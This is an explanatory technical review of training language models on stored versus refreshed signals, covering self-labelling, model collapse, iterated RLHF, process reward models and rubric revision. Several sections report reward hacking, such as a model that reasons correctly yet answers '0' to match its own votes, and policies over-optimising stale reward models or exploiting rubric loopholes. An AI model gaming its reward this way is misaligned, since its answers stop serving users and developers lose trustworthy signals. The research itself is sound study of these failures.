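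On a single question, stored and renewed labels usually lead a model to the same answer, but across many questions they reward very different behaviour. Suppose 70% of the stored labels are right. A model that matches every label gets the full reward, although it is wrong on 30% of the questions. A model that answers "0" to everything gets almost no reward, because few of the stored labels are "0". With renewed labels, the model that always answers "0" gets the full reward on every question, because all its solutions agree. A perfect model gets the same reward, so the reward can't distinguish between them.

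Stored labels are a fixed target, like the 30-minute label in the commuting app. They may be wrong, but the harm stops growing once the model matches them. Renewed labels change as the model changes, so they don't limit how far it can drift.

### How repeated labelling removes noise and then signal

Renewing labels can do harm even without a reward to exploit. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) calculated the effect in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The first model learns from n examples with noisy labels. In each later round, the current model labels n new inputs, and a new model learns from those labels alone.

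The effect of retraining depends on the ratio of parameters (p) to examples (n). If there are at least as many examples as parameters, the new model recovers the old one exactly, and further rounds change nothing. If there are fewer, many models fit the labels perfectly, and the method returns the one with the smallest weights. This discards any part of the old model that had no effect on its predictions for the n inputs. The discarded part includes some signal as well as noise left over from the original labels.

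Wu and colleagues give exact formulas for a case in which the inputs have variance s in one direction and 1 in every other direction. The true weights have length r and lie along the direction with the larger variance. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the original labels, let τ = p/n − 1, and let k = s/(s + τ). With many parameters and examples, the prediction error after t rounds is B + V, where:

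B = r²s(1 − kᵗ⁺¹)²

V = (previous V)/(1 + τ) + (τr²/s)k²ᵗ⁺²

B, the error from lost signal, grows because each fit keeps only a fraction k of the signal. V, the error from noise, starts at σ²/τ + τr²k²/s. Each round divides V by 1 + τ but adds a little new error, because the new inputs reveal a different part of the old model. The table shows the result for twice as many parameters as examples, with s = 25, r = 1 and σ² = 4.

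| Round | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

The total error falls for three rounds and then rises. It exceeds its starting value from round 13 and eventually approaches 25, the error of a model that predicts zero for every input. The early rounds help because each one halves most of the noise while losing only about 4% of the signal. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, so self-training either helps in every round or hurts in every round, depending on how noisy the original labels were.

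Weak features disappear first. In the example above, a feature with s = 25 keeps 85% of its strength after three rounds, whereas one with s = 2 keeps only 20%. A model can therefore get better on average while losing the weaker features it had learned.

More examples per round postpone the turning point. With the same noise and signal, the error is lowest after one round if there are four parameters per example, after three rounds if there are two, and after 18 rounds if there are 1.25. This fits the idea that small datasets cause the harm, where "small" means few new inputs per round relative to the number of parameters. More inputs are easy to collect because they need no verified answers.

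The proposed stopping rule needs no separate validation data. For each original labelled example, it adds a multiple of the first model's error to the current model's error and squares the sum. The added term corrects for the first model's earlier fit to those same labels. As the amount of data and the number of parameters grow, the average of these squares approaches the true prediction error plus σ². Since σ² is the same in every round, a developer can stop at the round with the lowest average. The correction uses the exact formula for a linear fit, so it can't be applied directly to a language model.

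Wu and colleagues saw similar curves when they trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. With 10,000 examples and moderate noise in the first labels, test error fell and then rose. With more noise, the improvement lasted longer. Larger training sets made the error fall faster and end lower.

### Keeping part of the target independent of the model

In this theory, the model trains on outside labels only in the first round. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) examines what happens if even a small part of the target still comes from outside.

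Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. The predictions then influence the watch times that the site uses to train its next model. Hardt writes the average watch time as αf* + βf. Here f is the current prediction, and f* is the stable signal, such as the video's quality, which doesn't depend on the model. The constants α and β measure the strength of the stable signal and of the feedback. If the site retrains by minimising squared error plus δ times the squared prediction, then:

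new f = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ)

The predictions settle at αf*/(1 + δ − β), and each round multiplies their distance from that point by β/(1 + δ). With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, they settle without a penalty, and the distance shrinks by 10% per round even though the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal. With β = 2 and no penalty, the predictions roughly double each round and grow without bound. Raising the penalty to δ = 4 makes the distance shrink by 60% per round. The predictions then settle at one-thirtieth of f*, which is much too small but still ranks the videos correctly.

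The theorem requires α to be greater than zero and the size of β to be less than 1 + δ. It also assumes that α and β are the same for every input and that there is enough data to estimate the average outcome exactly. The model may change how often each input appears, but it must not make any input disappear. Hardt proves similar results for classification.

Rescaling the predictions to a fixed length after each round can replace the penalty. It works for any positive β, unless the first predictions point exactly opposite to the signal. But strong feedback makes it slow. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, predictions that start at right angles to the signal may need up to 50 rounds to come within 10 degrees of it.

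If the strength of the feedback varies between inputs, the final ranking can be wrong. Suppose the stable part of the watch time is 0.3 for one video and 0.1 for another, but β is 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 0.6 and 1.0, which puts the worse video on top. With δ = 4 they settle at 0.067 and 0.024, which restores the right order. A penalty can therefore help even when retraining would converge without it.

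A stable signal can still be wrong. If the outside labels share a bias, retraining converges to that bias. Labels stored from an early model are completely stable, but they preserve that model's mistakes.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when developers train each new language model on text written by the previous one. Hardt analyses an idealised case with unlimited text, in which every new model exactly reproduces the word probabilities in its training data. If a share λ of that data comes from the previous model and the rest is real text, each round multiplies the distance from the real probabilities by λ. With 10% real text, the distance shrinks by 10% per round.

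With no real text, the idealised model never changes, so it neither improves nor collapses. In practice, a model can lose words because it learns from a finite sample. If a word makes up one in 1,000 words and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain the word. A model that exactly reproduces its data would then never write it again. With a sample of 10,000 words, the chance falls to about one in 22,000. A larger sample therefore slows the loss, but a lost word can return only through outside text.

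Many developers add new text to the old instead of replacing it. This also works in Hardt's analysis, but more slowly. If each round adds equal amounts of real and generated text, the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds.

### Why training on wrong votes can work

In majority-vote training with renewed labels, every label comes from the model, so the training lacks the kind of stable signal Hardt requires. Yet Shafayat and colleagues found that it worked very well at first. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems roughly matched its best when trained with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model reached about 75% of the final performance it achieved with true answers.

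Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They calculated how a training step would change a model's weights with voted labels and with true labels, using the same written answers for both. In all five models tested, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two expected changes pointed in the same direction to within measurement error.

A wrong label does little harm because training combines many problems in one update. In the models where Wilson and colleagues measured this, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter model, the vote was wrong on 76 problems. The researchers estimated that the combined update would still make right answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

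The mistakes on different problems also tend to cancel. If 100 mistakes push the weights in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about 10 times that of one mistake, whereas 100 correct labels that push in a shared direction have 100 times the push of one. The gap widens as the batch grows, so a large batch can still be useful when many of its labels are wrong.

Label errors that follow a common rule are a form of misspecification, and unlike random noise, they don't cancel. Wilson and colleagues measured the difference in the weight changes of real language models. When they reversed 20% of the correct-or-incorrect labels at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they reversed the same share by choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the similarity to the true update fell to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With 31%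 of the labels reversed this way, the update pointed slightly away from the true one. A bigger batch can't correct such errors, because they grow as fast as the signal does.

The agreement between voted and true labels held for individual updates, but the two training runs still diverged. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of 500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 84.5% when the model trained on true labels and 77.2% when it trained on votes. In a separate check after 10 steps, doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap. The errors from successive steps had a small shared component and accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. These runs lasted only 26 steps, so they help explain why majority voting works early on but don't show what happens after hundreds of steps.

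### How renewed labels fail

On DAPO, the accuracy of Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped sharply, while the model's reward and its KL divergence from the starting model rose steeply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, similar behaviour appeared after more than two passes through the data.

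*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that could still reason correctly after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, but had learned to give final answers that didn't follow from its reasoning. When asked how much sucrose was needed for a solution, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the model's other responses to each question also gave 0.

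Monitoring the votes may not reveal that a model is collapsing. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used majority votes as the reward for an 8-billion-parameter model, with about 250 problems in each round. With each of three random seeds, the model collapsed into endless repetition within three rounds. During the collapse in one run, the share of problems on which the vote was right rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, and the average share of solutions that agreed with the majority rose from 78% to 86%. Meanwhile, the share of test answers that reached the length limit before finishing rose from 47% to 96%.

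The votes came from training problems and the unfinished answers from harder competition problems, so the figures are compatible. But a developer who monitored only the votes would have seen the labels become more accurate and consistent while the model was failing. Results were also unstable when Xu and colleagues used the votes only to select solutions for the model to imitate. Accuracy on the competition problems changed by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 percentage points with three seeds. Imitating correct solutions from a stronger model raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points.

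### When stored labels are safer

Storing the labels prevents this kind of collapse because the model can't change the labels it is judged against, and so can't earn a higher reward simply by agreeing with itself. Shafayat and colleagues had the starting model vote on every DAPO problem once, saved the results, and trained on them. Training was much more stable than with renewed labels, and the model performed about as well as the one trained on renewed labels had at its best, so keeping the labels current brought no clear benefit.

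Stored labels become stale. Wilson and colleagues tested this by taking a model that had trained for 20 steps and labelling its answers again with the starting model's votes. These old votes were right on 33% of the problems, and the current model's votes on 35%, but the old votes produced only 63% of the useful part of the true-label update, compared with 98% for current votes. They also turned the update about 25 degrees away from the right direction, compared with 14 for current votes.

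Most of this difference is in the size of the update. Wilson and colleagues point out that a smaller update in the right direction acts much like a lower learning rate, and that common training algorithms largely compensate for it. Stale labels may therefore slow training somewhat without doing much damage. But the measurement covers one step of a model that had trained on renewed labels, so the effect of stored labels over a full run could be different.

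Stored labels are easiest to justify when developers can't tell whether the model is still improving. With renewed labels, developers have to stop training before the collapse, and they need some true answers to find that point. Shafayat and colleagues found that answers to only 1% of the DAPO problems were enough.

A compromise is to let the labeller change slowly. In one method from *Co-rewarding* (2025), the labeller's weights are a moving average of the model's recent weights. This gave more accurate labels than a labeller that never changed, and avoided the collapse seen with ordinary majority voting. A sudden change in the model affects the labeller only gradually, but the feedback loop remains.

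### A frozen writer and a closed loop

A model can supply its own training text as well as its own labels. In test-time training, a language model updates some of its weights while it is in use, so that it can remember more of a long text than it can attend to at once. If it updates on text it has written, each update changes what it will write and learn from next.

In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) separated this feedback from the other effects of learning from generated text. Each model first read about 8,000 tokens of a book and then wrote 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens, updating its weights after every chunk. The researchers periodically tested how well it predicted later passages of the same book. As a control, they ran the same model but discarded every update based on generated text.

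When the updates were kept, the error rose 3.01 nats more than in the control for a model with 125 million parameters, 6.00 nats more for one with 760 million, and 0.40 nats more for one with 3 billion. A rise of 3.01 nats means the model's probability for the correct next token is typically about 20 times lower. The harm was small at first and grew over many chunks.

They then had a frozen copy of the starting model write the text while a separate copy learned from it, so the learner's updates could no longer affect the text it learned from later. This removed more than 98% of the extra harm, leaving 0.05 nats for the smallest model and 0.07 for the middle one. The learner still made the same number of updates on generated text, and in the smallest model its weights moved even further than before, so neither the amount of generated text nor the size of the weight changes can explain the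 damage.

But a frozen source is safe only if it had not deteriorated before it was frozen. In another test, the researchers saved the degraded text from a closed loop, which made it as fixed as the frozen model's text, and gave it to a model that had adapted to different books. Reading the text raised the smallest model's error by 1.61 nats even when the updates were not kept, because the text remained in its context while it made its next predictions. When the updates were kept, the error rose by 3.87 nats.

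Real text also reduced the harm, and its timing mattered as much as its amount. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced chunks of real text left only about 6% of the harm. Grouping the same number of real chunks into bursts left about 60%. Using only 11 real chunks, evenly spaced, left 37%, so they helped more than the 33 chunks grouped into bursts.

The model's own training error is a poor guide to whether an update helps. In the smallest model's closed loop, updates lowered the error on the chunk they came from by an average of 0.035 nats but raised the error on the next real passage by 0.038. Luo and colleagues therefore tried keeping an update only if it did not worsen the model's predictions on a separate piece of real text. Under this rule, the smallest model kept 22 of 936 updates and ended within 0.07 nats of the control.

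The problem also occurs in models that weren't designed for test-time training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, updated with an ordinary training algorithm, got worse by 1.23 nats when it learned from its own text, but improved by 0.17 nats with the same kind of updates on real text.

### The size of the question set

An older experiment, from *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), is often taken as evidence that small datasets make repeated self-training harmful. The paper introduced a method called ReST-EM. In each round, a language model writes 32 or 64 solutions to every problem, and a program keeps up to ten correct ones. The developers then train the original model on these solutions and use the newly trained model to write the next set.

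On 7,500 mathematics problems, accuracy still rose slightly in the third round, from 41% to 41.9%. On 2,342 coding problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds made the model worse on new problems. Performance on the training problems kept improving throughout. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting to the small set of problems, and noted that the coding set was about a third the size of the mathematics set.

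The comparison can't establish that size was the cause, because the two sets also differed in subject and in how the program checked the answers. The researchers varied the number of mathematics problems, but only for a single round. Even 1,000 problems gave a large gain, and 4,000 did slightly worse than 2,000, perhaps because of random variation between runs. They also replaced the repeated rounds with one round that used three times as many solutions per problem. The resulting model's accuracy was 40.3%, so new solutions from an improved model helped more than extra solutions from the original model.

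ReST-EM also differs from majority voting by checking every solution against a known answer or a set of tests, so wrong labels can't account for most of the decline on the coding problems. Xu and colleagues found related losses with another method that keeps only correct solutions. After three rounds, average accuracy on a set of 1,163 problems had risen by 5.6 percentage points, but the model had lost the ability to solve 106 problems reliably. Retesting an untrained model would typically show about eight such losses by chance. As in Wu and colleagues' theory, an average improvement can hide the loss of things the model had already learned.

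For majority voting with renewed labels, a small dataset may be safer than a large one. Shafayat and colleagues trained and tested a model on the same 30 competition problems. The model soon gave the same answer on every attempt at a given problem, but its accuracy stayed high. Once all the solutions to a problem agree, each has the average reward and therefore an advantage of zero, so training on that problem no longer changes the model. The researchers conjecture that a large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the solutions disagree, until the model learns to remove the disagreement by giving the same answer to every problem. They did not test this by varying the number of problems while keeping the difficulty the same.

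Whether the model collapses also depends on how hard the problems are. A model trained on its own labels for only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, kept improving for three passes without collapsing and reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on the whole set with true answers. The easiest problems were those on which the most solutions agreed, so they could be chosen without knowing any answers. The smaller set was safer, presumably because its votes were more often right and the model could earn the reward by solving the problems.

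*Co-rewarding* tests the effect of adding data more directly. It rephrased every training question and applied majority voting to the original questions, the rephrased ones and both sets together. Combining the sets did not remove the instability. Training was more stable when the majority answer to each original question was used as the label for its rephrased version, and vice versa. The questions were the same, but a model could no longer earn a reward just by making its answers to one wording agree with each other.

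## Recomputing the signal as the model changes

When developers refresh a signal, they usually collect new data. The new signal is then both more recent and based on more information than the old one, so simply comparing the two doesn't show whether the recency or the added information helped. Several recent experiments partly separate these effects. In one, retraining a reward model on new comparisons greatly reduced over-optimisation over four rounds but did not eliminate it.

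### Four rounds of preference collection

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies a procedure that many AI developers already use. In each round, the latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a judge picks the better one. The developers train a new reward model on these choices and optimise a policy against it. That policy then writes the answers for the next round. Each reward model stays fixed during its round, so the policy still takes thousands of steps against it.

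Like Coste and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. Each round ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a KL penalty of 0.0001, a hundredth of the small penalty that stopped over-optimisation in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. Wolf and colleagues ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

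In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point had passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that began each round from the original weights kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains flattened after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

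The researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. Within a round, the two distributions became more alike until the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data. They diverged as the policy moved past that point, and did so fastest in the first round. The staleness explanation predicts this pattern, because a reward model should be most accurate on the kind of answers it was trained on.

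### Fresh data or more data

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the training data for each new reward model: using only the latest comparisons, drawing an equal-sized sample from all the rounds so far, and combining all the comparisons. The table shows each option in the fourth round, with the first round for comparison.

| Training data | Comparisons | Share from the latest policy | Gold score |
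|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000 | All | Below zero beyond about 200 nats |
| Latest only | 1,000 | All | Positive throughout |
| Equal-sized sample | 1,000 | About a quarter | Positive throughout, slightly above latest only |
| All data joined | 4,000 | A quarter | Positive throughout, and the highest from 50 to 200 nats |

The first-round and latest-only reward models were trained on the same number of comparisons, so quantity can't explain the difference between them. The policy also started from the same weights both times. But the later reward model was trained on answers from an already optimised policy, so its data better reflected the answers that optimisation would lead to. This is good evidence that the source of the data matters.

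Quantity also helped, since combining all the data gave the best results. The equal-sized sample was about three-quarters old data yet did slightly better than the latest data alone, so the older comparisons were evidently still useful. A policy that restarts from its original weights first writes answers like those in the early data and only later writes like the previous round's policy, so its reward model needs to cover both kinds of answers.

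The experiment didn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers, so we can't tell how much of the first-round collapse a larger initial dataset would have prevented. It might have prevented a lot. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences little better than chance, and Wolf and colleagues' first reward model was trained on only 1,000.

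Keeping the old reward models partly substituted for keeping the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both did nearly as well as using the joined data by the fourth round.

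### A new scorer and an old policy

Updating the reward model did not repair a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the previous round's policy and used the equal-sized sample, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Performance improved in every round when training used the same sampling rule but restarted from the original weights each time.

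Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy. A policy that writes nearly the same answer every time gives the new reward model few alternatives to reward. They also tried starting each round from weights partway between those at the start and end of the previous round. Results improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

Starting each round from the original weights makes it more like one-shot use. The policy's mistakes affect which answers go into the next dataset, but they don't carry over into the next policy's weights. However, each round has to relearn what the last one learned, which limits how much the policy can eventually improve.

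Further rounds are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem about models that influence their own future data. It guarantees convergence only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the answers of the policy trained against it. This condition resembles the limit on feedback in Hardt's analysis of retraining. PPO can violate the theorem's condition because a slightly different reward model may lead to a very different policy.

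### Scoring every step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, or each action in a longer task, not just the final result. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained one for ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, a 3-billion-parameter policy made 10,000 attempts, and an action's value was the average later success of the attempts that included it. Choudhury trained a process reward model on these values and optimised the policy against it, with a penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy.

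Success on new tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. The test set had only about 134 tasks, so the last increase amounts to three more successes. Within each round, success levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to over-optimisation.

In a longer run against a single process reward model, success fell from 82% to 70% after step 400, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement among them could serve as a warning, but all their scores rose together. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, disagreement among the reward models grew as the policy exploited them.

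A stale scorer was probably not the only reason that success levelled off at 73.9% in the first round. Choudhury kept the first process reward model and the same starting policy but took half of the training situations from an expert's games, and success peaked at 82%. With a prompt to try different strategies, it reached 84%, close to the 85.8% reached after a second round with a new scorer. So the policy could still learn to play much better with the first scorer if it encountered the right situations.

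Another of Choudhury's tests favours the small-dataset explanation. With values estimated from 10,000 attempts, success in one run fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then gave half the weight to advantages estimated from 70,000 attempts by a separate reference policy, which succeeded only 65% of the time. Training became much steadier and success reached 82%. The added signal was fixed and came from a different policy, but Choudhury says its larger sample counteracted the noise.

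### Updating the scorer at every step

Refreshing a process reward model is expensive if people have to mark every step. Estimating each step's value from further attempts takes about ten times as many rollouts. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, a method that needs only a verdict on the final answer. It uses a second language model as the scorer and defines the score of an answer as:

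score = β × log(probability under the scorer / probability under a reference model)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum with one term per token. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.2, that token's term is 0.69β. Training raises the total for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, and each token's term then serves as its reward.

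For every batch, the policy writes answers and a program checks them. PRIME first updates the scorer on the results of those checks, then uses the new scores to update the policy. This way, the scorer always learns from current answers, without extra rollouts or human labels.

On mathematics problems, PRIME learned from its samples 2.5 times as efficiently as training on the final verdicts alone, and its final performance was 6.9% better. Cui and colleagues say that updating the scorer during training was key. But this comparison is between training with and without token scores, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would disappear if the scorer stayed fixed.

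Recent data also may not correct a flaw in how the scorer assigns credit. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that this kind of scorer learns to match the total of its token scores to the final verdict, whereas the policy learns from the individual scores. If a two-token answer should score 1, giving all the credit to the first token fits the verdict just as well as giving it all to the second. Other answers may help determine which token deserved the credit, but it can't be read directly from a verdict on the whole answer.

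### Revising a grading rubric

For open-ended writing, no program can check the answer, so developers often give a judge model a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A fixed rubric can stop providing information, because a criterion no longer distinguishes between answers to a question once they all meet it. It may also miss new behaviour. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a language model for in-depth research, notes that rubrics written in advance do not adapt as the model explores new evidence.

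*RARE* (2026) includes an unusually well-controlled test of a single rubric revision while training a model to write video scripts. At the first revision for each of three types of video, training split into two branches. One kept the original rubric, and the other used a version revised using the previous three training steps. Both branches started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order for 20 steps.

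A separate judge, GPT-5.4, graded both branches against fixed criteria. The revised rubric's average lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20. These are modest gains from three checkpoints, and the runs were too short to show whether the revised rubric would also eventually stop helping. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of recency, because a revised rubric may be better than the original even if its author hasn't seen the policy's latest scripts. A third branch, with a rubric revised without those scripts, would separate the effect of recency from that of revision.

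A rubric can go out of date even when no weights change. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) used rubrics to improve an agent's harness, the software and instructions around a language model. Fixed rubrics improved performance on the tasks used for development, but in later rounds performance on new tasks lagged further behind, and the rubrics missed more of the agent's current weaknesses. The gap between development tasks and new tasks stayed smaller when the rubrics changed with the harness.

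But a revision can address only behaviour that has already appeared, as *RubricArmor* (2026) points out. A policy that finds a new loophole can exploit it until the next revision. *RubricArmor* instead simulates such exploitation and repairs the rubric before training begins.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the signal without rewriting the rubric. At each step, it grades all the answers to a question on the same random subset of the criteria. A policy then gains less from a template that satisfies only one combination of criteria. The method can't add missing criteria, though, so it can't correct a rubric that overlooks something important.

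Changing the rubric also makes progress harder to measure. If scores rise from 70 under the old rubric to 80 under the new one, the policy may have improved or the new rubric may be easier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that this problem is worst in long runs where the rubric and the policy keep changing together. *RARE* avoided it by keeping its final grading criteria fixed.

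*AMARIS* (2026) keeps one set of criteria permanently fixed and revises another. According to its instructions for revising rubrics, drastic changes while the model is learning well can destabilise the policy.

### New mistakes from the current model

Training problems can become too easy even when the scorer is a program that never goes out of date. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) worked with mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost always solved. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are right.

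If the model solves a problem with probability p, the problem's weight in training is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). This square root falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.22 when p is 0.95 and 0.10 when p is 0.99.

Kim and colleagues made the problems harder by starting the model with a mistake. They sampled 128 answers to each problem and picked 2,147 problems that the model had solved between 121 and 127 times. For each one, they took a wrong answer and kept just enough of its beginning that the model would solve the problem about half the time when it continued from there. They then trained the model to continue from these openings, which they call failure prefixes.

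After 600 steps, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had risen from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training for another 600 steps on the same openings brought no improvement. Collecting new mistakes from the step-600 model and training on those for 600 steps instead raised accuracy to 45.0%. A version that needed less computation, which kept the first half of each wrong answer, reached 44.8%.

These gains of 0.5 and 0.3 points are very small. In the better version, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has only 30 questions, and changed by no more than 0.3 points on any of the other four benchmarks. That one examination accounts for the whole average gain. Changing a minor setting in the first round, such as how hard the openings were, made a similar difference to the average. The experiment used one small model, so it is only weak evidence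 that refreshing helped.

It is also unclear why the old openings stopped working. Kim and colleagues mention two possibilities. The model may have learned to recover from the openings, which would reduce their weight in training, or they may now represent mistakes that the current model no longer makes. Either way, the old dataset mostly stopped helping but did not cause a collapse. The model still wrote new continuations at every step, and the program still graded them correctly, so only the openings were out of date.

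### A new target after every step

*Refresh or Realize?* (Chen, Zheng and Li, 2026) came closer to measuring separately how much a signal changes with the model and how much it changes with the data. It studied drifting models, which generate an image in one step. During training, a formula compares generated images with a sample of real ones and calculates how each generated image should change. The network takes a training step towards the changed images, which are held fixed as its target, and then the formula calculates a new target.

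In each of 40 tests, the researchers took one step towards a target and then compared two possible second steps, one towards the same target and one towards a target recalculated from the updated network and a new sample of real images. They measured the error on two further samples that neither step had used. In all 40 tests, the recalculated target reduced the error by more than the old one did, with a difference of between 0.30% and 1.49% and a median of 0.56%. Groups of eight tests shared the same network and pool of images, so the 40 results are not all independent.

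They also measured how far the target had moved. When they recalculated it from the updated network using the same real images, its similarity to the old target averaged 0.97, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. With new images, the similarity was 0.48. Changing the images therefore altered the target much more than updating the network did.

In terms of the worked example, two corrections estimated from independent samples in many dimensions have a similarity of about 1/(1 + r), where r is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the true correction. A similarity of 0.48 gives an r of about 1.1, so the noise in a target was roughly as large as the signal. On this reading, the main problem with a second step towards the old target is that it fits the same noise again, as the small-dataset explanation predicts.

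The sizes of the gains complicate that reading. The table shows the averages for each group of eight tests.

| Real images in sample | Training steps so far | Similarity with same images | Similarity with new images | Gain from new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 30,000 | 0.979 | 0.330 | 0.47% |
| 128 | 30,000 | 0.978 | 0.446 | 0.47% |
| 256 | 30,000 | 0.977 | 0.546 | 0.48% |
| 256 | 20,000 | 0.970 | 0.547 | 0.68% |
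| 256 | 10,000 | 0.948 | 0.553 | 1.32% |

The gain was practically the same with 64 images as with 256, although we would expect it to be larger with 64 if it came mainly from replacing a noisy sample. It was larger earlier in training, when changes in the network also moved the target more. This might be a sign of staleness, or there might just have been more left to learn. Chen and colleagues caution that the movement of the target doesn't predict the size of the gain.

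Settling the question would require a third version of the second step, towards a target recalculated from the updated network with the old images. Staleness would explain the gain if this step did as well as the one with new images, whereas the new data would explain it if this step did no better than the one towards the original target.

Using each target twice helped, but spending roughly the same time on new targets helped more. In full training runs with 30,000 targets, taking two steps towards each target instead of one improved FID, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones. FID fell from 7.56 to 7.26 with one random seed and from 7.60 to 7.30 with the other. In roughly the time those two-step runs took, training with one step per target could use 45,252 targets, which lowered FID to 6.98 and 6.93.

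The worked example suggests that a second step was safe because two steps moved the model very little. The danger from repetition depends on how far the repeated steps move the model, and with r near 1, the turning point would come about halfway to the target. In one measurement, even 32 steps took the network only about 3% of the way.

Unlike language models trained on rewards, drifting models have no reward model to exploit, and drawing another sample of real images needs no new human judgements. The result is therefore better evidence about noise in a repeatedly used target than about how often to retrain a reward model.

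### A fixed direction that prevented collapse

In *Supervising models with their own activations* (Gilley, 2026), a direction calculated once worked almost as well as one recalculated throughout training in a small network learning arithmetic with remainders. Gilley weighted the training examples so unevenly that two of the 2,822 supplied about half the gradient. The network learned the general rule, then repeatedly lost and relearned it. Its accuracy collapsed three times in 100,000 passes through the data and ended at 87.1%.

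Before each collapse, the few heavily weighted examples pushed one of the network's internal layers in nearly the same direction. Gilley calculated this direction, m, and removed it from the gradient, g, that passed back through the layer during training:

new g = g − (g·m)m

Here m has length 1, and g·m measures how much of the gradient points along m. If g is (3, 4) and m is (1, 0), the new gradient is (0, 4).

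Calculating m only once, as the first collapse was beginning, prevented every collapse and gave a final accuracy of 99.8%. Recalculating m every 100 passes also prevented every collapse and gave 99.9%.

This is consistent with the worked example, which used the fixed direction m only to remove a component from the gradient. Removing a component can't carry a model past its goal, as adding the same correction at every step eventually does. If the gradient has no component along m, the formula leaves it unchanged, so applying the formula a second time to (0, 4) still gives (0, 4). The rest of the gradient comes from the current network and the correct answers at every step, so the learning signal stays up to date.

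The harmful direction also happened to be stable. Directions from collapses up to 30,000 passes apart had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.93, so an old estimate was still nearly right. A fixed filter would be much less useful if the direction kept changing, and it could do damage if the network later needed to learn along the blocked direction.

With the frozen direction, about 97% of the variation in the layer's activity came to lie along a single line around pass 60,000. This was a sign of trouble, although accuracy did not fall. When Gilley kept recalculating the direction, that share stayed below 12.5%. The comparison used one small network and one random seed, so we don't know whether this concentration would eventually matter, or whether a larger model would have a single harmful direction to remove.

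### The costs of refreshing

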